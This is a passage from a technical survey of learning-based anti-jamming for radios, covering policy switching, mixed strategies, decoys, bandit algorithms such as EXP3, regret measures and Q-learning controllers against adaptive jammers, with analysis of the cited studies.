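where M₁[a, b] counts how often the first policy went from channel a to channel b and succeeded on both, M₂ does the same for the second policy, and each sum runs over all pairs of channels. They repeat the calculation for choices two or more slots apart. For the forward and reverse orders, R is zero for neighbouring choices. It would also be zero if one policy used only channels 1 and 2 and the other only channels 3, 4 and 5, but a single prediction table could then cover both policies. The training method therefore encourages both policies to use the same channels.

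With no jammer, the two trained policies were 80.5% and 71.5% accurate, so the radio should keep its original policy until an attack begins. It then checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots and loads the other policy if accuracy is below a threshold such as 40%. The paper reports average accuracy under attack as about 52% in its results section and 50% in its conclusion. The radio must train both policies in advance. The defence assumes nothing about the jammer except that it has only one model, which takes time to retrain. In the five-channel example, a jammer with a model of each policy could tell from two successive channels which policy the radio was using.

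### Telling an attack from a changed environment

A drop in accuracy may also mean that the channels have changed, in which case the radio should retrain. To test this case, Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the channel cycle with no jammer present. The accuracy of the radio with switched policies fell almost to zero, because both policies had learned the old cycle. Under jamming, the same radio's accuracy fluctuated around 55% and stayed above 20%, because the jammer had not learned both policies. The radio can therefore switch policies to find the cause of a drop. If accuracy recovers, it treats the drop as an attack and turns on the imitation defence; otherwise it retrains.

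The imitation defence doesn't allow this diagnosis, because accuracy returned to about 90% in both cases. In the test of the combined method, the radio used the less accurate policies for 8,000 slots, from the start of the attack at slot 2,000 until it switched to the imitation defence at slot 10,000.

Shuffling the whole cycle is easy to recognise. When a vehicle moves behind a hill, it may lose only some of its channels, and one of the two policies could still work well enough to falsely suggest an attack. Conversely, if several jammers block both policies at once, accuracy will not recover, and the radio will start retraining while still under attack.

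### Why retraining under attack can fail

A 2021 study by Wang and colleagues shows the danger of retraining under attack. It simulates two transmitter–receiver pairs sharing four channels whose fading changes over time. Each transmitter chooses a channel and one of five power levels, or stays silent. After the controller trained for 500,000 slots, the two links achieved a combined rate of about 8.4 bits per second per hertz.

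The jammer trained for 20,000 slots, 4% as long as the transmitters, and reduced this rate to below 1.5. It could jam two channels at once, each at the radios' maximum power. It did almost as well as an ideal jammer that always picked the same channels as the radios, and much better than one that chose at random. It probably trained faster because it had only six pairs of channels to choose from, while the two transmitters had 21 options each, or 441 combinations.

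Wang and colleagues then let the central unit retrain the controller under attack. In one run, the rate oscillated and then collapsed about 500,000 slots after retraining began. Because the jammer kept blocking the channels in use, transmitting brought little reward, and having only one link transmit could bring more than having both transmit. The network came to overestimate the value of "no transmission" and chose it much more often than transmitting.

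Their solution was to save 72 copies of the controller over 1.45 million slots of retraining, stopping before it collapsed. They chose the eight copies whose channel transitions were least alike and had the radios use them in rotation. Each copy retrained for only a short time before the next one replaced it. The average rate rose to more than 5. In one run, the jammer's training collapsed instead.

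This defence is slow. If a slot lasted one millisecond, the jammer could train in 20 seconds, but collecting the saved copies would take 24 minutes under heavy jamming. The central unit would then have to send eight models to every radio over links that the jammer might also be attacking. A military unit would do better to train and distribute the alternative policies before a mission.

The radios' average rate of more than 5 is also higher than the rate they achieved against the random jammer, so the learning jammer would have done more damage by picking channels at random instead of predicting. A better-designed jammer could detect its poor results and switch to random selection, so the defence cannot guarantee a rate of 5.

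### How to choose the probabilities

A mixed policy draws its action at random from chosen probabilities, and it can provide a guarantee if the designer chooses those probabilities correctly. Suppose that in each slot a user picks one of two channels, which carry 3 units and 1 unit of data, and a jammer blocks one of them. They choose at the same moment, and the user receives:

| | Jammer blocks the better channel | Jammer blocks the worse channel |
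|---|---|---|
| User picks the better channel | 0 | 3 |
| User picks the worse channel | 1 | 0 |

A user who always picks the same channel gets nothing once the jammer has learned the habit. If the user instead picks the better channel with probability p, the average is 1 − p when the jammer blocks the better channel and 3p when it blocks the worse one. As p rises, one average falls and the other rises, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal:

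3p = 1 − p, so p = 1/4

The user should therefore pick the better channel only a quarter of the time, which guarantees an average of 0.75 units per slot. An even split would guarantee only 0.5, because the jammer could always block the better channel.

The jammer's best policy follows in the same way. If it blocks the better channel with probability q, the user averages 3(1 − q) on the better channel and q on the worse one. Both averages equal 0.75 when q = 3/4. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. The user favours the worse channel because the jammer usually blocks the better one.

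With more channels, which carry v₁, v₂, … units, the user should pick each one with probability proportional to 1/vᵢ. If the user includes the k best channels and the jammer blocks one channel, the guaranteed average is

(k − 1) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/v_k)

Another channel is worth using if it carries more than the average the user can already guarantee. In the example, adding a third channel that carries 1 unit raises the guarantee from 0.75 to about 0.86. Using one that carries only 0.1 would lower it.

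Securing the guarantee lowers throughput when the jammer is weak or absent. With no jammer, the mixed policy averages 1.5 units instead of the 3 that the better channel carries. Against a jammer that blocks each channel half the time, the mixed policy averages 0.75, while always using the better channel would average 1.5. The guarantee holds only if the jammer chooses without knowing the user's draw. A reactive jammer can break this condition by detecting the transmission early in the slot and then jamming that channel. The transmitter and receiver also need a shared secret from which to generate the same draws.

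By the same calculation, the guaranteed accuracy in the 16-channel case is 50% if both sides know which two channels are good, since those two are worth 1 each and the rest are worth nothing. A jammer that learned the channel cycle and blocked one of the two good channels at random would hold any radio to about 50% accuracy, including one with an imitation attacker. The imitation defence's 90% accuracy therefore depends on the jammer continuing to follow the radio's choices. Wang and colleagues rewarded their jammer for matching the radio, which did little to encourage a different approach.

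### Limiting the chance of a hit

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, put a limit on how often the jammer should hit the radio. Their jammer uses the past record of transmissions to predict which channels are worth attacking, then commits to a fixed number of them before the radio forms its policy for the slot. If the jammer attacks channel k with probability h(k), and the radio uses it with probability π(k), the chance of a hit is Σ π(k)h(k). The radio begins with the policy p that its learning algorithm recommends and, if the chance of a hit is above the limit τ, changes it to

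π(k) = p(k) exp(−λh(k)) / Σⱼ p(j) exp(−λh(j))

It chooses λ so that the chance of a hit is exactly τ. This formula gives the policy closest to the recommended one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those within the limit. Suppose the radio plans to use two channels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the jammer attacks them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The chance of a hit is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. To meet a limit of 0.5, the radio must use the channels equally often, which requires λ ≈ 2.8.

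The guarantee is exact because the simulation gives the radio every h(k). A real radio would have to estimate these probabilities, perhaps with an imitation attacker. If each estimate is wrong by at most 0.1, the true chance of a hit is at most 0.1 above the limit. When every channel's risk is above the limit, no policy can meet the limit, so the radio uses the channels with the lowest risk.

Chen and Zhou report that the radio can trade data rate against risk by adjusting the limit. Their headline percentages measure how well the algorithm chooses between two ways of modelling channel quality, not how much protection the limit provides.

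### An ensemble of policies for dividing bandwidth

In the two-channel example, the user knows the payoff for every combination of choices, but a base station under attack has to estimate its payoffs from experience, and each of its possible policies is a neural network. *Robust Network Slicing* addresses this with a method called the Nash-equilibrium-supervised policy ensemble.

The simulation has five base stations, 30 moving users and 16 channels. Each base station earns a reward equal to the size of each request it completes in time, and loses the same amount for each one it fails. The jammer knows where the base stations are but receives no acknowledgements or rate reports, so encrypting the rate reports would not stop it. It measures the power on every channel in one slot and jams up to eight channels in the next. This cut the average reward from 19.47 to 9.16 and the share of completed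 requests from 93% to 74%. A simpler jammer, which attacked the channels that had been loudest in the last listening slot, reduced the reward only to 14.82.

The defender keeps five policies. After each slot, it records the reward in a table with one row for each policy and one column for each of five types of outcome, which it identifies from recent transmission rates. The average in each cell serves as the payoff. The defender then calculates the equilibrium probabilities σ for its policies, draws one at random and uses it for the next slot. It also keeps training all five, with the reward

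R(e) = u − ζ Σ σ(e′) · ρ(e, e′)

Here u is the reward from the network, ρ(e, e′) is the number of channels that policies e and e′ would both choose, and the sum covers all the other policies. The constant ζ sets the size of the penalty for overlap. Suppose two policies have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, they choose three channels in common, and ζ is 1. The more probable policy loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, while the less probable one loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The penalty therefore has little effect on the more probable policy and pushes the other towards different channels. If one policy is best whatever the jammer does, its probability should rise towards 1.

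*Robust Network Slicing* also gives the jammer an ensemble, with two policies, so that both sides randomise and keep learning. The table shows the defender's average reward:

| Jammer | Jamming power per channel | Defender with one policy | Defender with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.90 | 20.08 |
| One policy | Same as the base station's | 10.09 | 14.96 |
| Ensemble | Same as the base station's | 9.68 | 12.22 |
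| One policy | A million times higher | 3.58 | 11.15 |
| Ensemble | A million times higher | 2.25 | 11.33 |

The ensemble did not reduce the reward when there was no jammer, and it beat two other ensemble methods in every test with a jammer. At equal power, it recovered about half of the reward lost to a jammer with one policy, but only about a quarter of the reward lost to a jammer with its own ensemble. A defence can therefore look twice as good if researchers test it only against a simpler jammer. At the higher power, however, the ensemble helped slightly more against the jammer with an ensemble than against the jammer with one policy.

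The paper concludes that the two sides converge to the Nash equilibrium over all possible ensembles, but the experiment does not establish this. At the higher power, the jammer did slightly better against the defender's ensemble when using one policy than when using two, which should not happen if the jammer's ensemble were the best response. The difference is small enough to be noise. A more basic problem is that the equilibrium calculation treats the columns of the payoff table as the jammer's choices alone. The columns stand for patterns in recent transmission rates, which also depend on the defender's choices and on fading.

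### Several jammers at once

When jammers can block m of n equally good channels, a user who picks a channel at random gets through a fraction 1 − m/n of the time. In the two-channel example, two coordinated jammers could block both channels, and the user would never get through, however well it randomised. Randomised policies therefore work only when there are more usable channels than the jammers can block.

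Dong, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications*, compare a team of learning jammers with one jammer that can attack several channels. Each team member trains its own deep Q-network and chooses one channel and a power level. The members do not exchange messages, but they learn from the same measurements of the damage. Dividing the attack among four jammers leaves each with 75 possible actions (15 channels times five power levels), whereas a single jammer making all four choices has 75⁴, or about 32 million.

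Dong and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reduces the SINR to less than half its unjammed value. With five channels and the same total power, the team did better than the single jammer against every sender. Against a sender that stepped through the channels in order, the team succeeded 79.1% of the time and the single jammer 72.5%. Against a sender that switched abruptly between two channels, the figures were 93.2% and 82.4%. A team can also continue if one member fails, so destroying one jammer would not end the attack.

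The results are weak evidence about attacks on learned controllers, because none of the senders learns or responds to jamming. Some follow patterns that a few lines of code could predict. Even a random jammer succeeded 65.5% of the time against the sender that stepped through the channels in order, at the same SINR threshold. The jammers also learn from the SINR at the victim's receiver, which an enemy could not normally measure. The US Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work.

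### Decoys

Decoys, such as those Salehi and colleagues used, can reduce the chance that a jammer hits the real signal. If a radio sends one real signal and d decoys on separate channels, a jammer that can attack only one signal and can't tell them apart hits the real one with probability 1/(d + 1). One decoy halves the risk and two reduce it to a third, but the radio must transmit two or three times as many signals. If the jammer can identify the real signal with probability c and otherwise guesses, the risk is c + (1 − c)/(d + 1). With one decoy and c = 0.5, that is 75%, so decoys need to resemble real traffic closely.

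Decoys can also waste a reactive jammer's time. Frisbie and Younis (2023), in *AI-Enabled Jammer Deception Using Decoy Packets*, simulate a jammer that searches one channel after another for ZigBee signals, which low-power sensors use. The jammer stops searching while it attacks a decoy. A deep reinforcement learning algorithm that learned when and where to send decoys was twice as effective as sending them at random. The algorithm also requires the network's nodes to share measurements and rewards, and an adversary could jam or falsify those messages.

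*DeepFake* (Huynh, Hoang and colleagues, 2020) describes a transmitter that uses the jamming signal to send data. The transmitter first sends a fake signal. If a reactive jammer attacks it, the transmitter switches to backscatter, encoding bits by reflecting the jammer's signal instead of generating its own. A stronger jammer gives the transmitter more power to reflect. A jammer that recognised the fake signal could defeat the scheme by staying silent, but that would leave the channel clear.

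The effect of decoys on delay matters when a unit sends position reports. If a radio sends a new report every slot and each arrives with probability s, the latest report at the receiver is on average about 1/s slots old. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.6 would cut that age from five slots to fewer than two. *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (2024) studies this measure, called the age of information, and finds that a decoy can help keep reports timely. It also examines the trade-off between signal strength and the risk of detection.

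A learning jammer might recognise decoys by their timing or power, so the radio should vary both, as it does its choice of channel. Falsified acknowledgements, like those that Shi and colleagues tested, could also help. However, in the tests by Frisbie and Younis and by Huynh and colleagues, the jammer reacts to whatever it detects and does not learn to spot decoys.

### Jammers that retrain against the defence

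A jammer can change its behaviour without learning, as in the 2025 simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues. The jammers in *Robust Network Slicing* and in the studies by Wang and colleagues retrain while the defence is running, but mostly towards the goal they had before the defence started.

*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, September 2026) simulates a jammer that tries to evade detection while disrupting a radio link. The transmitter and receiver hop to another channel whenever the receiver detects jamming. The jammer has no access to the detector, but infers from the transmitter's signal whether its last attack triggered a hop. It uses reinforcement learning to balance damage against the risk of detection. Aissou and colleagues report that it was 33% more effective and 67% stealthier than an earlier learning jammer.

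The detector also learns during operation. It records the energy on each channel over a series of slots, and a neural network maps this record to a point in a space where ordinary traffic and each known type of jamming have their own regions. To label a new record, the detector makes two altered copies, one shifted in time and one with added noise. If both copies fall in the same region, the detector gives the record that region's label. If both fall outside every region, it adds a new category of jamming. If the copies disagree, it does not use the record to update the regions. Against the new jammer, this detector was 20% more accurate than an earlier one.

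These percentages are gains over earlier methods, so they don't show how much traffic gets through when both sides learn. The jammer also has two advantages that would be hard to obtain in the field. It overhears every acknowledgement, and it removes its own signal perfectly, so it can listen on a channel while jamming it.

A jammer could also evade the detector by changing its attacks gradually, as an adversary could with the adaptive reward filter in the previous section. Each time the detector accepts a record, it moves the centre of the ordinary-traffic region a fraction η of the way towards the new point. If η were 0.1, ten successive records at the region's edge could move its centre by a full radius, provided that they all lay in the same direction and no normal traffic pulled it back. The detector continues to train on its original labelled examples, which may slow this drift. It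 could also keep a fixed copy of the original region and raise an alarm when the current one has moved too far from it, but this would cause false alarms if the network's normal traffic changed during a mission.

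## Adapting online to a jammer that changes

Most of the defences described so far depend on preparation, such as policies trained before the mission or an imitation of one type of jammer. A radio that meets an unfamiliar jammer has to learn while it operates. The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each time slot, the radio picks one of K channels and finds out whether that transmission failed, but not what would have happened on the other channels. The model requires no assumption about how the jammer chooses its targets.

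*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys algorithms for this problem and evaluates them by their regret. In the basic version, regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single channel in hindsight. If the loss is 1 for a failed slot and 0 for a successful one, a radio that fails 3,000 times when the best channel would have failed 2,500 times has a regret of 500.

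A radio that picks channels deterministically cannot guarantee low regret, because a jammer that knows its rule can block every channel it picks. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that, for any such radio, some sequence of losses produces a regret of at least half the number of slots. The radio therefore needs a mixed policy. Unlike the user in the two-channel game of the previous section, it does not know the payoffs, so it must learn its probabilities from its own losses.

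### EXP3 step by step

The standard algorithm is EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". It starts with a probability of 1/K for every channel and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a channel at random, picking channel i with probability p(i).
2. Estimate the loss of every channel. For the chosen channel, the estimate is the observed loss divided by p(i). For all the others, it is zero.
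3. Add the estimates to a running total L(i) for each channel, and calculate the new probabilities:

p(i) = exp(−ηL(i)) / Σⱼ exp(−ηL(j))

The division in step 2 corrects for how rarely the radio tries a channel. If the jammer always blocks a channel that the radio picks one time in 16, the estimated loss is 16 when the radio picks that channel and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, the true loss.

The constant η sets how strongly the probabilities respond. For a run of T slots, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi set η = √(2 ln K / (TK)), which is about 0.0059 for 16 channels and 10,000 slots. If the first transmission fails, the chosen channel's total rises to 16 and its probability falls only from 6.25% to 5.72%, so EXP3 needs many failures before it abandons a channel.

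With this η, the average regret is at most

√(2TK ln K)

For 16 channels and 10,000 slots, that is about 942 losses, or 0.094 per slot. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per slot would take about 887,000 slots, or 15 minutes if a slot lasts one millisecond. If the radio doesn't know T in advance, the bound is 41% higher. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

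The bound applies to regret averaged over the radio's random draws. Regret in a single run can be much higher, because dividing by a small probability produces very large loss estimates. A variant called Exp3.P controls this. In the same example, it keeps regret below about 5,600 with 99% probability, but that is still more than half the number of slots.

### Low regret with poor service

In the 16-channel simulation described earlier, two good channels rotate among the 16. If each channel takes an equal turn, it works in one slot in eight, so a radio that stays on the best fixed channel succeeds about 1,250 times in 10,000 slots. A radio with a regret of 942 would succeed about 308 times and still meet the EXP3 bound. The trained actor-critic controller, which picks a good channel about 95% of the time, would succeed about 9,500 times. Its regret would be about −8,250, because it beats every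 fixed channel.

The EXP3.S algorithm is designed for a tougher benchmark, the best sequence of channels that changes at most s times. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses a result for it that corresponds to a regret of about √(7KsT ln(KT)). With 16 channels, 10,000 slots and eight changes, this comes to 10,362, which is more than the radio could lose. With a million slots, it is about 0.12 per slot, which could be useful against a jammer that moves every couple of minutes. EXP3.S offers no guarantee against the rotating pair, which moves in 95% of slots.

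A bandit algorithm could instead choose among rules such as "after a success, move to the next pair in the cycle". Its regret would then measure how far it falls short of the best rule. But the outcome of such a rule depends on what the radio did in earlier slots, and ordinary regret doesn't account well for that dependence.

### When the jammer reacts to past choices

Suppose a radio can transmit at high or low power. An unjammed high-power transmission carries all its data, for a loss of 0, and an unjammed low-power one carries 70%, for a loss of 0.3. The jammer blocks the slot after each high-power transmission, and a blocked slot has a loss of 1 at either power. If the radio always transmits at high power, the jammer blocks every slot after the first.

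The radio nevertheless has zero ordinary regret. In each slot after the first, the jammer was already going to block it, so staying quiet in that slot alone would not have reduced its loss. But a radio that had been quiet from the start would have lost only 0.3 per slot. Ordinary regret doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated by changing the radio's choices one at a time while holding the jammer's responses fixed.

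Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret. If fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) is the loss in slot t after choices x₁ to xₜ, and Xₜ is the radio's actual choice, the two measures are

ordinary regret = max_y E[ Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]

policy regret = E[ Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min_y Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

In the example, the loud radio's policy regret over 10,000 slots is 9,999 − 3,000 = 6,999. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adversary that adapts.

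No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every such adversary. For any radio, Arora and colleagues construct a jammer that makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of slots, T. The jammer picks a channel that the radio will choose first with some probability p. If the radio chooses that channel first, every later slot fails on every channel; otherwise, every slot succeeds. The radio loses about pT slots on average, whereas a radio that stayed on any other channel would have lost none. With 16 equally likely first choices, that is about 625 losses in 10,000 slots.

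The theorem applies even to radios that randomise their choices. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the benchmark is the best fixed choice, and that the jammer can remember the radio's first choice for ever. The jammer in the proof must also be able to block the whole band for the rest of the mission, which few jammers have the power to do.

Arora and colleagues give a second example, in which the jammer needs less power. The jammer repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each channel's loss equal to the radio's probability of choosing it. These probabilities add up to 1, so the jammer can do this by blocking one channel per slot. EXP3's probabilities become equal, and the radio loses about one slot in 16. Against the same jammer, a radio that stayed on one channel would lose a share of slots that shrinks toward zero. The policy regret therefore grows in proportion to time, but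 many users could tolerate losing one slot in 16.

A useful guarantee is possible if the jammer's behaviour depends only on the radio's last m choices. The radio keeps each channel for a batch of τ slots, with τ greater than m, and gives EXP3 the average loss of the batch as if it were a single slot. Only the first m slots of a batch then reflect the jammer's response to an earlier channel. If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's regret over J slots, the policy regret is at most

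τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For EXP3 with the best batch length, this grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The same rate applies when each change of action adds to the loss (a switching cost), as it does for radios that must retune. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) shows that a learner can achieve √T regret if it observes the loss of every action, not only the one it took, and switching costs are the only complication. A wideband sensor might provide that information, but it would not restore the √T rate against a general jammer with a short memory.

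The table shows the most a radio with 16 channels can lose per slot beyond its benchmark, leaving out the smaller terms in the formulas.

| Jammer | Benchmark | Algorithm | 10,000 slots | 1,000,000 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the radio's choices | Best fixed channel | EXP3 | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| Ignores the radio's choices | Best sequence with eight changes | EXP3.S | No guarantee | 0.12 |
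| Remembers one slot | Best fixed channel | EXP3 in batches | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Policy regret still has a weak benchmark for frequency hopping, a radio that never changes channel. Against a jammer that jams the channel the radio last used, that radio loses almost all its transmissions. Nearly any hopping radio therefore has low policy regret, including one that stays on each channel for several slots, giving the jammer time to find it.

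### Rewards that are only sometimes corrupted

EXP3 is designed for an adversary in every slot, so it learns slowly when jamming is occasional. If channel conditions are random but stable, other algorithms, such as upper confidence bound (UCB), can keep regret proportional to the logarithm of T. UCB scores each channel by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for channels tried less often, then picks the channel with the highest score.

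Such algorithms are fragile because a small amount of corruption can make the learner discard the best channel altogether, as *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) explains. One response is to use an algorithm that works for both random and adversarial losses, as in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016). Another is to assume a limit C on the total corruption and look for algorithms whose performance declines gradually as C grows. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) traces this approach to *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018).

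In *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020) assume that in each slot the adversary attacks with probability ρ and can change the reward by any amount. The radio scores each channel by its median reward, which a few extreme values cannot move far. But the median of one sample is that sample, so if the adversary corrupts the first reward from the best channel, a UCB algorithm that uses medians may never try that channel again. Guan and colleagues therefore force the radio to retry every channel from time to time, less often as the run goes on.

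The researchers, several of whom work for the defence company Lockheed Martin, tested the median-based algorithms over the air with software-defined radios, which few of the bandit studies do. The radios used five channels in the 1.2 GHz band with average SINRs of 41, 37, 35, 31 and 28 dB, and jamming reduced the SINR to between 5 and 10 dB. The jammer attacked 12.5% of slots in one test and 30% in another. In runs of 2,000 two-second slots, the median-based algorithms learned to choose the best channel every time. The ordinary versions, and an earlier median method without forced retries, did not keep regret logarithmic.

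The proof does not cover these settings because the experiment used an exploration constant of 4, and the theorem requires at least 686, which would mean trying each channel more than 5,000 times. Both tests are within the theorem's limit on attack rates, which is 34% for channels 4 dB apart with a standard deviation of 1 dB. They are evidence that the method works with far less exploration than the theorem requires.

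A radio that chooses channels by their medians can also stay on a jammed channel when it should switch. Suppose a jammer reduces the 41 dB channel to 7.5 dB in 30% of slots and never jams the 37 dB channel. By the rate formula given at the start, the first channel averages about 10.3 bits per second per hertz and the second 12.3. The median-based radio stays on the first channel because its median is still close to 41 dB. Guan and colleagues' regret would be zero, because it counts the rewards the channels would have given without the attack. That measure suits false feedback, where the data arrived and only the report was wrong, but real jamming destroys data, and the regret should count that loss.

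### Several radios choosing at once

When several radios share the channels, two that pick the same channel collide and both transmissions fail. *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (2017) distinguishes versions of this problem by what the radios learn after each slot. In the hardest version, a radio whose transmission fails cannot tell whether there was a collision.

Sawant, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Coordinate in a Decentralized Cognitive Radio Network*, add jammers to the problem. Their N radios have no central controller and do not know at first how many other radios or jammers there are. The radios estimate both numbers from their collisions, rank the channels, and then step through the best ones in an order that keeps the radios on different channels. The J jammers attack J of the best N channels at random in each slot, so the radios may gain by spreading over w additional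 channels.

With four radios, two jammers and no other traffic, each radio gets through half the time if the radios use only the best four channels. If the radios spread over eight channels while the jammers stay on the best four, each radio gets through in (4 × 0.5 + 4)/8 = 75% of slots. Spreading doesn't help if the extra channels are usually busy or if the jammers follow the radios. Sawant and colleagues prove that their algorithms have constant regret with high confidence against the jammers they describe, and they report that tests on software-defined radios supported the approach.

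Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions*, show how much these guarantees depend on the jammer's behaviour. In each of the six algorithms they examined, including the three by Sawant and colleagues, a single attacker could cause regret proportional to T with a number of collisions that grows only as the logarithm of T. The radios use collisions to count one another, settle on separate channels or even signal each other, so a few false collisions can leave them with the wrong arrangement for the rest of the run.

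Mahesh and colleagues' algorithm, RESYNC, discards rewards from slots with a collision and makes the radios restart their exploration together if the attack may have disrupted it. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of hostile collisions, C, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid linear growth in C. Each radio must be given the total number of radios and a unique number of its own. A military unit could set both before a mission, but losing a radio would make the total wrong.

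The restarts are expensive. RESYNC works in epochs of T₀ + 2N² + N slots, where

T₀ = 8K ⌈ log(2K²T) / Δ² ⌉

and Δ is the difference in average reward between the Nth and (N+1)th best channels. With four radios, 16 channels, a million slots and a Δ of 0.1, an epoch lasts about 257,000 slots, so the run has room for only three. One hostile collision during exploration can cause a restart, so two well-timed collisions might keep the radios exploring for the whole run. That is consistent with the proof, since the regret is still proportional to C, but each collision can cost a quarter of a million slots.

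If the radios can tell hostile collisions from friendly ones, a second version of the algorithm reduces the loss from each hostile collision to the order of K, or 16 in this example. Sawant and colleagues describe one way to tell them apart. After a collision between friendly radios, each hears a negative acknowledgement, but a jammer blocks the acknowledgement along with the transmission. A jammer could defeat this method by staying silent during the acknowledgement, so the radios would need an authenticated way to recognise one another.

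*A Game-Theoretic Learning Framework for Multi-Agent Intelligent Wireless Networks* (2018) describes a simpler hardware test, in which two transmitter–receiver pairs shared five channels with a sweeping jammer. The pairs learned to avoid the jammer and each other well enough to send pictures. A sweeping jammer repeats the same pattern, so the test does not show how the radios would cope with a jammer that adapts.

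### Q-learning against a reactive jammer

Reinforcement learning can account for the jammer's reactions by including them in the state. Sagduyu and colleagues do this with the Q-table described at the start, which has two rows and 101 power levels. Their jammer changes position every 5,000 episodes of 200 slots each, so the radio has to adapt three times.

Sagduyu and colleagues say the radio recovers within a small number of episodes after each move by the jammer, but they show the recovery time only in plots. The total rewards give an idea of how much the radio loses while adapting. A radio that always knew the jammer's position, and stayed just below its detection threshold, would earn about 38,290. The Q-learning radio earned 36,552, or 4.5% less. It begins by choosing at random and takes about 4,600 episodes to reduce its random choices to 1%. By a rough calculation, random choices explain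 around four-fifths of the shortfall, so the radio lost little while adapting to the jammer's moves.

These results assume a jammer with a perfect sensor. When Sagduyu and colleagues added sensor noise with a power of 0.001, which is 1/200 of the jammer's lower threshold, the total fell to 31,265. The jammer decides from a single noisy sample, so the radio probably has to stay well below the threshold to avoid detection.

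In another version, the radio also chooses among six modulations, and the reward is

log₂(M) × (1 − bit error rate)

where M is the number of signal levels the modulation uses, and log₂(M) is the number of bits it sends at a time. This reward overstates what gets through under jamming. Even random guessing gets half the bits right, so a transmission that the jammer has ruined still earns about half of log₂(M). Most real packets would be useless with that many errors. The radio fixed at full power earned 12,060 under this reward, compared with 429 when the reward was the achievable rate. The learned controller earned 37,054.

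With two channels, the jammer stays on a channel with probability 0.8 after hitting a transmission there, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. After a hit, it therefore makes sense for the radio to switch channels. The radio's table cannot represent this rule because the state does not record which channel the radio last used. The radio can only learn a rule such as "after a hit, use channel 1". Adding the last channel to the state would expand the table from two rows to four and might improve the result.

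### A controller trained against a learning jammer

The jammer in that simulation follows fixed rules. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, 2025) trains a radio's controller against a jammer that learns at the same time. The radio is a small battery-powered device that shares five channels with licensed users and can recharge from radio signals. In each one-second slot, one neural network decides whether to transmit or recharge, a second chooses the channel, and a third sets the power between 0.01 and 0.1 W. The jammer also picks a channel, and its reward is the negative of the radio's data rate.

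An earlier controller from the same group, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks* (2025), faced a jammer that attacked for a random number of slots and then rested. In the newer simulation, the radio had a lower data rate against the learning jammer than against a random one. The three-level controller had a higher data rate than one that made all decisions in a single network, and it came closest to an ideal radio with perfect knowledge.

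After about 1,000 episodes, the jammer was on the radio's channel in only about 2.5% of transmission attempts. This figure overstates how well the radio can evade jamming, because the radio observes whether the jammer is active in the current slot. It is penalized for transmitting into jamming, so it learns to avoid jamming it can already sense. This information would come too late against a jammer that starts at the same moment as the transmission or waits to hear it first. If both sides had to choose among five channels at the same moment, a jammer that chose at random would hit the radio 20% of the time, whatever the radio did.

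Abdolkhani and Hamouda report a hit rate close to 100% at the start of training, when the radio is still choosing channels at random. This is also odd, because a jammer that commits to one of five channels would match a random choice only about one time in five. Either the jammer had some information about the radio's choice, or the hit rate measures something else.

Training time would be a problem in the field. An episode has 30 slots, so 1,000 episodes would take more than eight hours if each slot lasted a second. Sagduyu and colleagues' radio needs about 920,000 slots just to finish most of its random exploration, which would take 15 minutes if each slot lasted a millisecond. Both controllers would have to do most of their learning in a simulator before a mission, then adapt during it.

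### Speed, exploration and memory

Learning quickly makes a radio easier to mislead. Suppose a jammer leaves channel A clear for 5,000 slots while blocking each of the other channels half the time. It then starts blocking A in every slot and continues to block the others half the time. When the change happens, EXP3's running loss totals are about zero for A and 2,500 for each of the others. The difference shrinks by half a loss per slot, so EXP3 takes about 5,000 more slots to rank A below the rest. A Q-learning radio with a learning rate of 0.1, which values A at 1 and the others at 0.5, leaves A after seven blocked slots.

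But a jammer can also block seven slots to drive the Q-learning radio off A and then leave, which is the reward poisoning described earlier. The same seven blocked slots would hardly change EXP3's probabilities. How fast the radio should adapt depends on how long the jammer is likely to stay, and the jammer can change that after observing how the radio responds.

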